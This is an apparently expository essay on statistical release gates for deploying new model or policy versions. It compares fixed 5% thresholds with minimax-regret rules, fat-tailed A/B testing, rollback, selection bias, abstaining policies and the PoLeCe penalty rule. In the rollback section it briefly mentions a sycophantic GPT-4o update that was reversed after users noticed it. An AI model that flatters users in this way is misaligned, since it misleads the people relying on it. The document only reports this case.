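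This comparison shows the clicks lost to an oversized test more than those lost to a strict threshold, because both tests deploy the higher-scoring page even if the difference isn't significant. To estimate the effect of a strict threshold from the same figures, suppose one page is the incumbent and the small test has a 5% gate. Without the gate, the small test gains about 1,540 clicks over no test at all. The gate would give up about 190 of those clicks but reduce the share of released pages that are worse from 10% to about 1%. A strict threshold loses fairly few clicks when candidates differ this much.

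Another criticism comes from minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a decision's result is than that of the best possible decision, and the minimax-regret rule keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can. The rule needs no assumption about how often candidates are better. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) credits Charles Manski's 2004 work with reviving interest in such rules for choosing treatments, and cites Jörg Stoye's 2009 work on finite samples.

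If the standard error is again 1 point, releasing on any positive estimate gives an expected regret of at most 0.17 points, whether the candidate is better or worse than the incumbent. The 5% gate reduces the largest expected regret from harmful candidates to 0.008 points but raises the largest from good ones to 0.84. The latter occurs when the candidate is about 1.45 points better than the incumbent, in which case the gate rejects it 58% of the time. A team that minimizes its largest regret would choose the 5% gate only if regret from a harmful release counted about 100 times as much as regret from a missed improvement. The weight was 20 in the previous model because it assumed a known distribution of gains, while minimax regret depends only on the worst case.

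Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, also reject a fixed 5% rule. In their model, a company should release an innovation whenever its posterior mean is positive. The posterior mean is the expected true gain, given the test result and the company's experience with earlier innovations. In the normal model above, it is half the estimated gain, so any positive estimate is enough to justify release.

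*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020) focuses on fat tails, meaning that a few innovations have effects far larger than the rest. It examines about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and finds tails so heavy that the fitted distribution has no finite variance. Most of the value then comes from rare big successes, which even a small test can detect, so a company should run many small tests instead of a few large ones.

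This only partly supports leniency. When the average innovation is harmful and the tails are fat, the best threshold, measured in standard errors, rises as tests get smaller, because a modest positive result in a tiny test is almost certainly noise. The threshold falls toward zero as tests get very large. A fixed 5% level is therefore too lenient for the smallest tests and too strict for the largest. Fat tails also reduce the value lost to a strict gate, since the rare big successes that provide most of the value would pass it anyway. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to newer products, and note that faulty experiments can make tails look fatter than they are.

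### When caution pays

These criticisms are weaker where a bad release does lasting harm. Feit and Berman accept that their method is unsuitable when decision makers are averse to risk or a poor choice would be very harmful, as in clinical trials. In the normal model, a harmful release under the simple rule loses just under half a point on average. If each harmful release also has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the 5% gate and the simple rule are equally good when the accident does as much harm as losing about 120 points. If the accident does more harm than that, the gate is better.

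This assumes that harmful scores and accidents occur together. An update that raises accuracy may still leak private data, and a smaller α on accuracy would not prevent that. The team would do better to test for leaks separately, with a strict error limit, and use a looser limit for accuracy.

Easy rollback has the opposite effect. Suppose a version normally serves for a year, but the team detects and reverses any harmful release within a month. A lost point then counts only a twelfth as much as a gained one, and the simple rule yields 0.34 points per candidate, compared with 0.15 for the 5% gate. OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because users quickly noticed the change, but a one-point loss in accuracy is harder to notice. Detecting it after release takes about as many labelled items as certifying a one-point gain before release, so a team can count on rollback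 only if its monitoring collects that much data.

Switching costs also justify a higher threshold, since a new version may require new documentation, staff retraining or another round of approval. If these costs are equivalent to k points of gain, a release is worthwhile only when the posterior mean exceeds k. In the normal model, the estimate then has to exceed 2k, so a 5% gate makes sense if switching costs are equivalent to about 0.8 points. Feit and Berman left these costs out of their calculations but suggest adding them.

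Selection bias affects any rule that takes estimates at face value. Under the simple rule, released candidates in the normal model have an average estimated gain of 1.13 points but an average true gain of 0.56. Candidates that pass the strict gate are also overestimated, with an average estimated gain of 2.34 points and an average true gain of 1.17. A team with many past experiments can use them to correct each new estimate, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to doing so.

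The correction is only as reliable as the history it is based on. Suppose a team assumes that its candidates are as good as the incumbent on average, but a new automated search produces candidates that are each 0.2 points worse. If the team tests 100 of them with independent errors and releases the one with the highest estimate, it will almost certainly release a harmful one. A gate that divides α among the 100 tests limits this risk to 5%, wherever the candidates came from. This is the best argument for a fixed error limit when a team has little experience with its candidates or has just changed how it produces them.

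### More power at the same error limit

A team may be able to release more improvements without raising α if it proposes candidates that are easier to certify. Suppose a new policy changes every user's treatment. It gains 4 points for 30% of them and nothing for the rest, so the average gain is 1.2 points. If the policy instead kept the incumbent's choice for the other 70%, the average gain would be the same, but those users would add no noise to the paired comparison. If each changed decision adds the same variance, the gate would need only about 30% as much data.

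Sawarni and colleagues' method looks for such policies when there are two treatments. It first finds the policy with the highest estimated value, then collects others that score almost as well. Where one of these disagrees with the best-scoring policy, the evidence doesn't clearly favor either treatment, so the method lets the policy abstain. During training, an abstention earns the average of the two treatments' results plus a small bonus. A larger bonus makes the policy abstain more often.

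The method trains one candidate for each of several bonuses and uses the incumbent's choice wherever a candidate abstains. It then tests the candidates on separate data, starting with the smallest bonus, and the first one whose lower bound is above zero replaces the incumbent. The experiments used five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, so each candidate had to pass at α/5. This raises the critical value z from 1.645 to 2.33, so each candidate needs about 60% more data for the same power.

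Sawarni and colleagues compared the method with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement, one using a finite-sample bound and the other a t-test, and with a simple alternative that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. The data were artificial, with five features per person, two of which determined the better treatment. They varied the noise, how much the incumbent could be improved, and the sample size, which ranged from 200 to 5,000.

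With 500 observations or fewer, the simple alternative did best. The stricter level for each of the five tests and the extra split of the training data may partly explain this. With 1,000 observations or more, the abstention method did best, and the policies it released also had the largest average gains. Its rate of harmful releases stayed similar to those of the other methods as noise increased. It is uncertain whether the advantage carries over to real decisions, because the best treatment in these experiments followed a simple rule.

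If no candidate passes, the team still has to decide whether to collect more data. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) study the easier question of whether any better policy exists. They show that finding the best policy can take more data than finding a better one. Under certain conditions on the learning method, finding a better one takes more data than showing that one exists. These comparisons limit the false positive rate and require missed improvements to be equally rare for each task. A team could therefore learn that collecting more data is worthwhile before it can say which policy to release.

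### Choosing the penalty

The multiplier z in the lower bound can also be seen as a price on uncertainty. Chernozhukov and colleagues study rules that choose the policy with the highest value of

estimated value − k × standard error

With k = 0, the rule picks the highest estimate. A release gate is a special case with two options, the incumbent and the candidate. The incumbent's gain over itself is zero, with no standard error, so the candidate is released only if its estimated gain exceeds k standard errors.

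Their own rule, PoLeCe (for "policy learning with confidence"), sets k so that the lower bounds for all the policies hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the bound for the chosen policy needs no further correction for selection. For α = 0.05, k is found by repeatedly simulating the estimation errors of all the policies together and taking the 95th percentile of the largest error, in standard errors. For 100 candidates with independent errors, k is about 3.28, nearly the same as with the Bonferroni correction. If the candidates are variants of one model and their errors are correlated, k is smaller. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on the estimates being close to normally distributed.

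One of their examples divides a budget among eight US programs for adults. An employment support program has the highest estimate, $1.39 of benefit per dollar of net public cost, with a standard error of $1.11. Health insurance for single adults has an estimate of $1.16 and a standard error of only $0.04. The rule with k = 0 puts all the money into employment support, whose lower bound is −$2.14. PoLeCe uses a k of about 3.2, puts 97% into health insurance and guarantees at least $1.04 per dollar.

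A rule with a better guarantee may not do better on average. Chernozhukov and colleagues ran simulations based on data from three field experiments. The table gives the regret of each rule as a percentage of the best policy's value. The last two columns give the 95th percentile, which only 5% of runs exceeded.

| Outcome | Average, k = 0 | Average, PoLeCe | 95th percentile, k = 0 | 95th percentile, PoLeCe |
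|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles shots | 8.0 | 8.9 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Measles shots per dollar | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Health savings | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Days worked | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

For measles shots, PoLeCe did slightly worse on average but avoided the worst outcomes. For health savings, it did worse both on average and in the worst outcomes, because the best policy also had the least precise estimate. A release gate has the same weakness, since the candidate that differs most from the incumbent is usually the hardest to measure, even if it is the best.

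The paper concludes that no single value of k is right for every case. A decision maker who cares only about the average should set k to zero, while a risk-averse one should choose a positive value that reflects how much risk they will accept. PoLeCe's k has the advantage of coming with a guarantee people can interpret. Another option is to show decision makers the policies that different values of k would select and infer k from their preferences. A release team could do this with its past candidates if it later measured their true gains on fresh data. It could replay the gate at several values of k, count the harmful releases and missed improvements at each, and choose one before testing the next candidate.
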